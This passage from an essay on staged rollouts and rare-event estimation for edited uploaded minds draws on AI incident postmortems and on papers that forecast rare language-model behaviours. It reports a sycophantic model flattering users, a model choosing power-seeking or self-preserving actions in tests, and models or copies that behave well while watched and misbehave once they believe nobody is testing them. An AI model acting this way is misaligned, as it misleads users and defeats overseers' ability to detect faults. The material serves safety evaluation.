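The test is also poorly suited to rare catastrophes. A reaction that affects 1 copy in 1,000 changes the distribution by at most one part in 1,000. By the formula that Lindon and colleagues use, the test needs about 34 million copies in each group before its bands are narrow enough to detect that difference. If breakdowns have no other cause, an operator who simply counts them needs only about 3,000 copies. An operator could use the general test for ordinary changes in mood or work, and count catastrophes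 separately.

### Faulty releases that passed

Google Cloud failed worldwide on 12 June 2025 because of a fault that a canary release had missed. Ventrata, a company that depends on the service, reproduces Google's full incident report on its customer status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). The fault was in Service Control, which checks whether each request to Google's cloud services has the necessary permission and quota. A new version with additional quota checks had gone out region by region from 29 May without trouble, because the faulty code ran only after a certain kind of policy change and none occurred during the rollout.

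Two weeks later, somebody added a policy that contained blank fields. Google's databases copied it around the world within seconds, and the program crashed in every region. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and finished switching off the faulty code within 40, but full recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes in one large region.

This resembles the case of the sister's photograph. Google released the program gradually, but it released the data that triggered the fault all at once. It now plans to release such data in steps, with time to detect problems. An operator of copied minds could likewise open the family albums to a few thousand edited copies before everyone else. Major changes to the copies' surroundings would then need canaries, just as changes to the copies themselves do.

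Google also believes it would have caught the fault if engineers had been able to switch on the new checks region by region. That seems right only if a policy with the same blank fields had come up while the checks were on in only a few regions. Otherwise, the checks would have been on in every region before the fault appeared, just as the program was.

OpenAI had a different problem in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and that its automated evaluations also looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. It completed the release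 on 25 April and began to reverse it three days later.

Because people often like flattery, a trial with more users would only have made the company more confident in the wrong conclusion. The formula with 1/s doesn't cover this case, since it assumes that a metric sometimes misses the harm, whereas here the harm could raise users' approval. An edit that made copies eager to please could pass in the same way if the operator relied on ratings from the copies' supervisors.

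OpenAI's checks amounted to hundreds of signals, according to an estimate in Interconnects. None of its pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy specifically, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The update also combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the part of the training that limited sycophancy.

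Anthropic's canary groups also missed faults in 2025. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three bugs that made Claude models give worse answers in August and September. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. The symptoms also differed between types of hardware, so users' complaints did not point to a single cause.

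One of these bugs affected more requests after its release. From 5 August it sent about 0.8% of requests for one model to the wrong servers. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they distributed traffic, and two days later the share reached 16% in the worst hour. A canary trial in early August could have measured the 0.8% perfectly and still underestimated the later peak twentyfold. A user whose request went to the wrong server was also likely to be sent there again, so some users had repeated trouble while many noticed nothing.

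Similar complaints returned in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes to its coding tool, Claude Code, and two related products. Anthropic had corrected all three changes by 20 April. A summary on a personal blog, ice-ice-bear's *Anthropic's April 23 Postmortem* (2026), lists the causes as a changed default setting, a caching bug and a line in the model's standing instructions that lowered an evaluation score by 3%.

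If a change lowers a model's task completion rate from 80% to 77%, an evaluation needs about 2,900 tasks for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Running both versions on the same tasks would reduce that number, but an evaluation with a few hundred tasks could still easily miss the drop.

### Setting the size of each stage

After a clean canary trial, companies usually extend a release in stages. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) proposes a way to calculate how large each stage should be. The company first chooses a loss budget and the largest acceptable chance of exceeding it. The loss is the difference between each person's outcome with the change and without it, summed over everyone who receives the change. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so the method estimates the difference using a control group.

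The company divides the acceptable chance of overspending the budget among the stages. If that chance is 5% overall and ten stages share it equally, each gets about 0.5%. After each stage, the method updates a posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each average effect is given the results so far. It then chooses the largest next stage that keeps the chance of overspending within that stage's allowance. If no size qualifies, nobody new receives the change. Li and colleagues never give the change to more than half of the users in a stage, so that the rest can serve as the control.

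If the control group is so large that its average is practically known, the calculation is roughly as follows. Let b be the remaining budget, μ the estimated average loss per copy, τ the uncertainty in that estimate, and σ the standard deviation of the loss between copies. The next stage can have m copies as long as

mμ + z√(m²τ² + mσ²) ≤ b,

where z is about 2.58 for an allowance of 0.5%. The first term is the expected loss and the second is a margin for bad luck. For large stages, most of that margin comes from uncertainty about the average, because an error in the average affects every copy.

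Suppose the edit changes how many hours of work a copy completes in a month, with a standard deviation of 5.5 hours between copies. The 3,000 canaries show no average loss, and with that many canaries τ is about 0.1 hours. If 10,000 hours remain in the budget, the next stage can have about 37,000 copies. If the canaries had lost an average of one hour each, the next stage could have only about 7,700.

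Li and colleagues tested the method in five kinds of simulated release, running each 5,000 times and allowing a 5% chance of exceeding the budget. In four of them, the method exceeded the budget about 1.2% of the time. In the fifth, the effect grew worse at every stage, and the method failed to keep the risk within the limit because it based each stage's size on earlier, milder results. An edit whose contradictions accumulate as copies get older could cause the same failure.

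The method also works only if harms are limited in size and common enough to show in the data. Suppose the memory edit leads 1 copy in 100,000 to commit an act of sabotage that causes the loss of a million hours. Three thousand canaries will probably include no such copy, so the calculated limit for the next stage will still be 37,000 copies. That stage then has a 31% chance of at least one act of sabotage, and each act would cause a loss of a hundred times the budget.

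Adding up the losses also lets gains cancel them. If 999 copies each gain an hour and one loses 999 hours, the total is zero. A company may accept that when the loss is advertising revenue, but it is much harder to accept when one mind has broken down so that 999 others could work slightly faster. The sum also fails when harms combine, because the method assumes that one unit's treatment does not affect another's outcome. A thousand soldiers who change sides together could do far more damage than a thousand who do so separately.

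For catastrophic reactions, an operator can instead use a fixed schedule and stop at the first case. If the total starts at 1,000 copies and doubles at each stage, it passes a billion after 20 doublings. The table shows the 95% upper bound on the reaction rate at several points if no cases have appeared. It assumes that the reaction is scattered, that the metric detects every case, and that each stage lasts long enough for the reaction to appear.

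| Doublings completed | Copies exposed, all clean | Upper bound on the rate | Most breakdowns to expect in the next step | Most to expect among all remaining copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 in 334 | 3 | 3 million |
| 5 | 32,000 | 1 in 10,700 | 3 | 94,000 |
| 10 | about 1 million | 1 in 342,000 | 3 | 2,900 |
| 15 | about 33 million | 1 in 10.9 million | 3 | 88 |
| 19 | about 524 million | 1 in 175 million | 2.7 | 2.7 |

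The figure for the next step hardly changes, because the bound falls as fast as the number of new copies grows. As with the earlier limited-horizon forecasts, a clean step mainly bounds the likely harm from the next one.

Unlike repeated significance tests, these repeated bounds don't need a correction for peeking. A bound can be wrong only if the trial has stayed clean for so long that, at the true rate, the chance of doing so was at most 5%. Any later wrong bound requires the same clean run, so the chance that any of the 20 bounds is wrong is still at most 5%.

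The schedule protects far less against a reaction the copies share, such as the one to the photograph. Doubling the number of different situations as well as the number of copies would be safer, though new situations may run out long before new copies do.

Google suggests that a small first stage should rely on the clearest signs of trouble, such as crashes, and that later stages can add metrics that need more data. For copies, the operator might count only breakdowns among the first 1,000 and start comparing moods after the number of copies has doubled several times.

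### What could serve as a metric for a mind?

Behaviour is the easiest to measure. The operator can record whether a copy finishes its work, quarrels with colleagues or stops answering messages, and can collect the same records from a billion unedited copies. But a capable mind may compensate for a fault. Claude's recovery from isolated mistakes helped to hide a fault from Anthropic's evaluations. Similarly, a copy working as a competent clerk could keep the accounts in order for months while becoming convinced that everyone around it was lying, and its work might decline only when the damage was hard to reverse. A copy that had turned against the operator could also behave well on purpose.

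The operator might detect such a breakdown earlier by asking each canary how it feels and whether anything in its past seems wrong. It would also be sensible to let copies, and those who work with them, complain without being asked, since users' complaints led to the investigation in both of Anthropic's cases. But a copy can't report losing a memory it doesn't know it had. If the edit makes copies more agreeable, it may also make their answers more favourable, just as the users who tried the sycophantic model seemed to approve of it. Copies of one template are likely to be equally reluctant to complain, so thousands of reassuring answers may all be unreliable for the same reason.

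The operator can also read a copied mind's entire internal state, which is not possible with a person. This could show distress that the copy conceals or has not noticed. But the edit itself changes that state, so a simple comparison with unedited copies would flag every canary, and the operator has to know which differences matter. For its example service, Google recommends error counts and response times over processor use, because a program can use more processor time without harming its users. Unusual activity in an edited mind could likewise be harmless adjustment. Reading a copy's internal state may also invade its privacy. At Anthropic, privacy rules limited engineers' access to users' conversations and made the bugs harder to find.

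To learn which patterns matter, the operator needs examples of copies that broke down, and there may be few. Suppose a method of reading internal states correctly flags all 20 known breakdowns. By the same reasoning as the zero-event bound, it could still miss up to 14% of similar breakdowns. If those 20 copies broke down from overwork, the 14% may not apply to a copy that breaks down because a photograph contradicts its memory, since that copy may show a different pattern.

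## Can a rare reaction be estimated before any canary shows it?

If none of the 3,000 canaries breaks down, the operator can learn more by measuring how close each one came, because a count of zero doesn't distinguish canaries that stayed calm from those that nearly collapsed. Suppose each canary has a distress score from 0 to 100 and breaks down at 100. After the edit, 100 canaries go above 60, ten go above 70 and one goes above 80, so the number falls by a factor of ten for every ten points. If that pattern continues, 1 copy in 300,000 will reach 100, and about 3,300 of the billion copies will break down. The zero-event bound from the same trial allows for up to a million breakdowns.

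Estimating a rare reaction before any canary shows it requires a graded signal that rises before the reaction happens, and a pattern in the scores that continues beyond the highest one in the sample. Hydrologists make the same kind of estimate for floods higher than any on record. Researchers have recently tried it on AI models, where they can check the forecast against a much larger sample collected afterwards.

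### Forecasting from the worst cases

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request 999 times and comply on the thousandth. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a given request produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. This is the same as θ(x), the chance that a copy reacts in situation x, with the request as the situation. Even if a model refuses all 1,000 requests in a test, their elicitation probabilities can differ enormously, and the largest show how close the model came to complying.

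Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

using natural logarithms. A probability of 1 in a million becomes −2.63, 1 in 1,000 becomes −1.93, and one half becomes 0.37. The score has no upper limit, so a line drawn through the scores can never predict a probability above 1.

They then take the ten highest scores in the test. For each one they note S, the share of requests that score at least as high, and they fit the straight line

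log S = aψ + b.

Setting S to 1/n gives the score that one request in n should exceed, and reversing the conversion turns this score back into a probability. The straight line is based on extreme value theory. For many distributions, the largest of a large number of random values follows one of three patterns. In one, the Gumbel distribution, the share of values above a high level falls exponentially as the level rises, so its logarithm falls in a straight line. Jones and colleagues assumed this pattern and tested how well it predicted.

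In an invented example, an operator knows the probability that a copy breaks down in each of 3,000 situations. The tenth highest probability is 1 in a million and the highest is 1 in 1,000. On a line through those two points, the worst probability rises to its square root each time the number of situations grows tenfold.

| Number of situations | Breakdown probability in the worst one |
|---|---|
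| 300 | 1 in a million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 3.2% |
| 300,000 | 18% |
| 3 million | 42% |

A trial with one canary in each of the 3,000 situations would have only a 0.13% chance of showing at least one breakdown. But if the line continues, and each of the billion copies faces its own situation, about 5,000 of them will break down. Nearly all of that risk comes from situations worse than any in the trial.

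Even if a straight line is correct, ten scores give its slope only to within about a third. One standard error in either direction changes the 18% in the table to 7% or 34%.

### How good were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 kinds of dangerous chemical and biological information. For each, they had an AI model write 100,000 requests designed to extract it. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the worst-query risk, which is the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. For comparison, they forecast the same risk with a log-normal fit, which amounts to fitting a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

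The average error was 1.7 powers of ten (a factor of 50) for the straight-line method and 2.4 powers (a factor of 250) for the log-normal fit. The straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If the 1.7 average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, a factor of about 3,000.

It underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. Overestimating is the safer bias, although Jones and colleagues found in a related test that the overestimates grew with the length of the forecast.

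Another of their tests is closer to what an operator wants to know after a clean trial. They took samples in which no request had an elicitation probability above some threshold, such as one half, and forecast how common requests above that threshold would be in a larger set. The straight-line forecast was off by a factor of six or seven on average, while the log-normal fit was off by a factor of 2,000 or more. Averaging the forecasts from many samples reduced the straight-line error to a factor of about 2.4. Much of the error in a single forecast therefore comes from which ten requests happen to score highest.

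The researchers also tested for behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet many different standing instructions, such as to act as a health assistant, and asked it to choose between two actions, one of which would increase its power or keep it running. They used samples in which no instructions made the model more likely than not to choose that action, and forecast how often instructions would. The forecasts were off by a factor of 11 on average. The researchers acknowledge that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does when it can act freely.

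All these models date from 2024, and several generations have replaced them since. There is little reason to think the mathematics depends on the generation, but the shape of the tail might, so an operator would have to check that shape again for each kind of mind.

The forecasts also assume that the test requests and the later ones come from the same distribution and differ only in number. If the main population faces different situations from the canaries, the fit will not show it. Going from 3,000 canaries to a billion copies also means extrapolating across five and a half powers of ten, whereas Jones and colleagues forecast at most about three beyond their samples.

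An operator could extrapolate less far by releasing the edit in stages and refitting the line after each stage. In the example, the forecast for the worst of 30,000 situations is 3.2%. Once the release has covered that many situations, the operator can compare this forecast with the measured figure before relying on the next forecast. Jones and colleagues suggest a similar use for AI models, tracking the highest elicitation probability so far as a running measure of danger.

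Obtaining the probabilities is a harder problem. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, so Jones and colleagues could usually read off the chance of a particular dangerous answer after a single pass through the model. A simulated brain provides no such number, so the operator would have to run a copy many times in each situation and count the breakdowns. A smaller test used repeated sampling in this way, with at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each request, and its forecasts of worst-query risk had an average error of only 0.17 powers of ten. But 100 runs in each of 3,000 situations would take 300,000 runs, and would still miss most breakdown probabilities below 1 in 100.

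### Estimating small probabilities with fewer runs

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) had earlier examined how to measure such probabilities with a limited number of runs. Wu and Hilton estimated how often each of three very small models, given random text, would produce one particular token. They used about 4.3 billion random inputs to establish the true rates, which ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. They then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 uses of the model, too few for random inputs to show most of the target tokens even once.

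The most accurate methods tested used importance sampling, with inputs chosen to make the rare output more likely. Another method extrapolated from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, without needing to find any input that produced the rare output. It was less accurate than importance sampling but better than drawing inputs at random.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applied importance sampling to the answers of larger models. It first showed that a single answer to each request can be misleading. When Llama-3.1-8B always gave its most probable words, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When 10,000 answers to each request were sampled at random, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

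To estimate how often this happens, they make a deliberately unsafe version of the model. They compare its internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, find the direction in which the two differ, and partly remove that direction so that the model refuses less. The unsafe version then answers the request k times. If p(x) is the probability that the original model would give answer x, q(x) is the probability under the unsafe version, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimated rate is the average of

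h(x) × p(x)/q(x).

For example, if the unsafe version is 10,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one ten-thousandth of a harmful answer. The estimate is unbiased as long as the unsafe version can produce everything the original can. It is precise only if the two versions are fairly similar, so Angell and colleagues blend the unsafe version with the original, or switch back to the original after the first few tokens.

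These estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Five hundred answers were enough to estimate a rate of about 1 in 10,000, although at that rate 500 directly sampled answers would include no harmful ones 95% of the time. The direct samples contained only 10,000 answers per request, so the comparison cannot confirm the smallest estimates, some of which are below 1 in a billion. It also relies on another AI model to judge which answers are harmful, and it covers only single exchanges with models that do not reason before they answer.

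One of their results makes extrapolation look less reliable. They had another AI system reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request, about spreading hostility to foreigners, the chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was about 1 in 8 million in the original wording and 28% in the worst rewording. If the effect of a memory edit depends as strongly on how a colleague phrases a question, two situations that look the same to the operator could carry very different risks.

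Angell and colleagues could still use 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst risk among the other 70%. That test was fairly easy, since a random split would usually put rewordings of the same request in both parts.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues describe the field as "still in its infancy" in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026). Further methods have appeared since, including one in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026).

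### Paired runs from one saved state

Two other methods suit minds whose state an operator can save and restart. Both are proposals based on an analogy with computer simulation, and nobody has tried them on copied minds.

In a paired run, the operator saves a canary's state, runs it once with the edit and once without, and records the difference in distress. The operator does this for every canary, including those that stay well, because the aim is to measure small changes. The drug-trial comparison described earlier repeats only the runs that end in a breakdown.

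Pairing removes the differences between copies from the comparison. If distress scores have a standard deviation σ among copies, and the two runs of one copy have a correlation r, the variance of the difference is

2σ²(1 − r).

If σ is 15 points and r is 0.9, the difference has a standard deviation of 6.7 points. About 350 pairs then give an 80% chance of detecting an average rise of one point, at the usual 5% false-alarm rate. Comparing separate groups of edited and unedited copies would take about 3,500 copies in each group.

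A single badly affected copy also becomes easier to recognise. Suppose the edit adds 50 points to the distress of 1 copy in 1,000, so about three of the 3,000 canaries are affected. An affected copy that started at the average would end up 3.3 standard deviations above it, where chance alone would put about one canary. But its own change would be 7.5 times the standard deviation of the canaries' changes, which chance would practically never produce.

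Changes in distress after the edit are also a better basis for forecasting than raw scores. The ten most distressed canaries may be copies with miserable jobs who were nearly as distressed before the edit, in which case a line fitted to their scores would forecast the effects of those jobs. Fitting the line to the ten largest changes instead would come closer to forecasting the effects of the edit.

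Pairing does not raise the chance of sampling a rare susceptible copy. If the edit affects only 1 copy in 100,000, 3,000 pairs still have a 3% chance of including one. Pairing also helps less as the two runs diverge, and not at all if their correlation r falls to zero, so the operator should compare them over hours or days rather than months.

### Splitting the path to a breakdown

Multilevel splitting, a technique from statistical physics, breaks one rare event into several common ones. Suppose a copy passes through distress scores of 40, 60 and 80 before it breaks down. The probability of a breakdown is then the chance of reaching 40, multiplied by the chances of going from 40 to 60, from 60 to 80, and from 80 to a breakdown.

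The operator starts 1,000 runs of a saved copy. About 100 reach a score of 40, and the operator saves each of these at that moment, stops the others, and continues each saved state ten times. The continuations need new random numbers or different events, because otherwise all ten would do the same thing. Of these 1,000 continuations, about 100 reach 60, and the operator repeats the process at 60 and again at 80. If one run in ten passes each of the four levels, the estimated breakdown rate is

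0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 10,000,

from about 4,000 runs. If the operator simply ran the copy 4,000 times from the start, no breakdown would occur two times in three.

If every run at a given level has the same chance of reaching the next, the standard error of this estimate is about 19% of the rate. It would take about 280,000 direct runs to be as precise. With nine such levels, 9,000 runs would be enough to estimate a rate of 1 in a billion with a standard error of 28% of the rate.

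Real runs at the same level will not all be equally likely to break down, and many share part of their history. In the example, the roughly 100 final breakdowns would come from only about 40 of the original 1,000 runs. If something early on determines who breaks down, the estimate depends on those few histories and is less certain than the 19% suggests. The original runs should also cover many situations, since splitting a thousand runs from one quiet office measures only the risk in that office.

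Splitting also causes more copies to collapse, about 100 compared with about 28 in a direct trial of the same precision. The operator could avoid these collapses by stopping every run at 80 and extrapolating the last step, but would then have to guess the most important of the four probabilities.

Researchers have tried versions of splitting on language models. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) periodically shift more of their sampling to the partly written answers that seem most likely to end in the rare event. This is the closest parallel to continuing the copies nearest a breakdown. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than direct sampling on both small and large models, without first building an unsafe version.

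Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used splitting on Wu and Hilton's small models. They moved through possible patterns of internal activity, rather than continuations of text, toward those that would produce the rare token. On average, the splitting estimates were closer to the truth than Wu and Hilton's extrapolations, which tended to be too high, but the splitting errors varied more from token to token. They note that someone who fears missing a danger more than raising a false alarm might still prefer the method that overestimates.

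### When the signal misleads

A copy that has forgotten its sister's death may show no distress until it sees her photograph. Its score then goes from 10 to 100 in a minute, so the intermediate levels give no warning. Splitting is still correct on average here, but the estimate from a single trial can be far off. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 10,000, with half the breakdowns building up gradually and half coming without warning. In 19 trials out of 20, none of the 1,000 starting runs breaks down suddenly, and the estimate is usually about half the true rate. In the other trial, one run does, and the estimate is about ten times too high.

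Wu and Hilton give an extreme example of a missing warning, a program that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. A failed attempt doesn't show whether it came close, so no search will find an input that produces a chosen output. The probability of that output is still easy to calculate by treating the outputs as random. Knowing how a mechanism works can therefore give a rate when there is no graded signal, but nobody understands how a mind reacts to a missing memory that well.

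A copy that is turning against its employer may also hide the signs. Wu and Hilton discuss a similar worry, that an AI model might look for clues about whether it is in training and misbehave only once training is over. They suggest estimating the probability of catastrophic behaviour over a range of inputs wide enough to include anything the model could meet in use, even if only rarely. For copies, that range would have to include situations in which the copy is convinced that nobody is testing it.

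Other signals work at first but fail near the threshold. A copy's reported distress might rise to 80, then drop to 40 because the copy has become too withdrawn to complain. An operator using splitting would then discard the runs closest to a breakdown and continue those in which the copy is merely unhappy. Only records of copies that broke down after earlier edits could show whether scores keep rising until the breakdown, and distress may follow a different course after this edit.

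The tail can also change shape beyond the highest score in the sample. In the example at the start of this section, the number of canaries fell tenfold with every ten points. A bell curve that matches the counts above 70 and 80 predicts about 860 breakdowns among a billion copies, instead of 3,300, and a power law predicts about 7,100. The operator can test both curves against the count of 100 canaries above 60, and neither fits it well.

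No such test can detect a change that starts at higher scores. Suppose every copy that scores above 85 loses the ability to sleep and then breaks down. About 1 copy in 9,500 would then break down, or 105,000 of the billion, which is 32 times the forecast. There was a 73% chance that none of the 3,000 canaries would reach 85, so the trial could easily have produced the same results.

Parulekar and Liu ran into a milder form of this problem. Their method assumes a shape for the tail of the model's internal activity, and it produced some severe underestimates for random hexadecimal strings. They traced these to the assumed shape rather than too little sampling. They also warn that the extreme patterns their method reaches may not correspond to any real text. Similarly, manipulating a copy's simulated brain to raise its distress could produce states that no event in its life would cause.

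### Provoking the reaction on purpose

The operator can try to cause a breakdown instead of extrapolating. In a stress exposure, edited canaries would see the family albums, meet relatives who mention the funeral, go without sleep, or talk to an interviewer who keeps pointing out contradictions in their past. This can expose reactions that extrapolation misses because they have no warning signs.

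Finding a reaction through a deliberate search does not show how often it would occur naturally. Jones and colleagues point out that a search for failures can find some that are too rare ever to come up in use, and can miss others because it is aimed at the wrong place or ends too early. Parulekar and Liu also distinguish finding a failure from estimating its probability. If an interviewer makes a canary break down after three weeks of hostile questioning, the edit may still be harmless to every copy that never meets such a person.

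When the stress is an ordinary event, the operator can separately measure how often it occurs naturally. Suppose ten canaries see the photograph and all ten break down, and records of the main population show that 1 copy in 50,000 comes across a picture of the sister in a month. The edit would then cause about 20,000 of the billion copies to break down each month. That number would change if the employer opened the albums to everyone, so it is more useful to report the chance of seeing the photograph separately from the chance of breaking down after seeing it.

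Other kinds of stress, such as a direct change to the simulated brain, have no natural frequency to look up. The weights that Angell and colleagues use would solve this if the operator could calculate how likely the unaltered copy was to behave the same way. A language model provides those probabilities for each token. For a simulated brain, the operator could instead alter the simulation's random numbers, making those that tend to raise distress more common. The operator would know exactly how much more common, and so could calculate a weight for each run.

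A mind uses many random numbers in a day, and the mismatch between altered and natural runs adds up. By Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule, if each of 1,000 independent random choices adds only 0.01 to the divergence D, the total is 10, and a reliable estimate needs around exp(10), or 22,000, runs. With 2,000 such choices, it needs nearly 500 million. The operator could keep the number manageable by altering only the random choices in the first few minutes after the edit and letting the rest of each run proceed naturally, much as Angell and colleagues return to the original model after the first few tokens. That would work for a breakdown that begins in those minutes, but would help little with one that depends on a conversation three weeks later.
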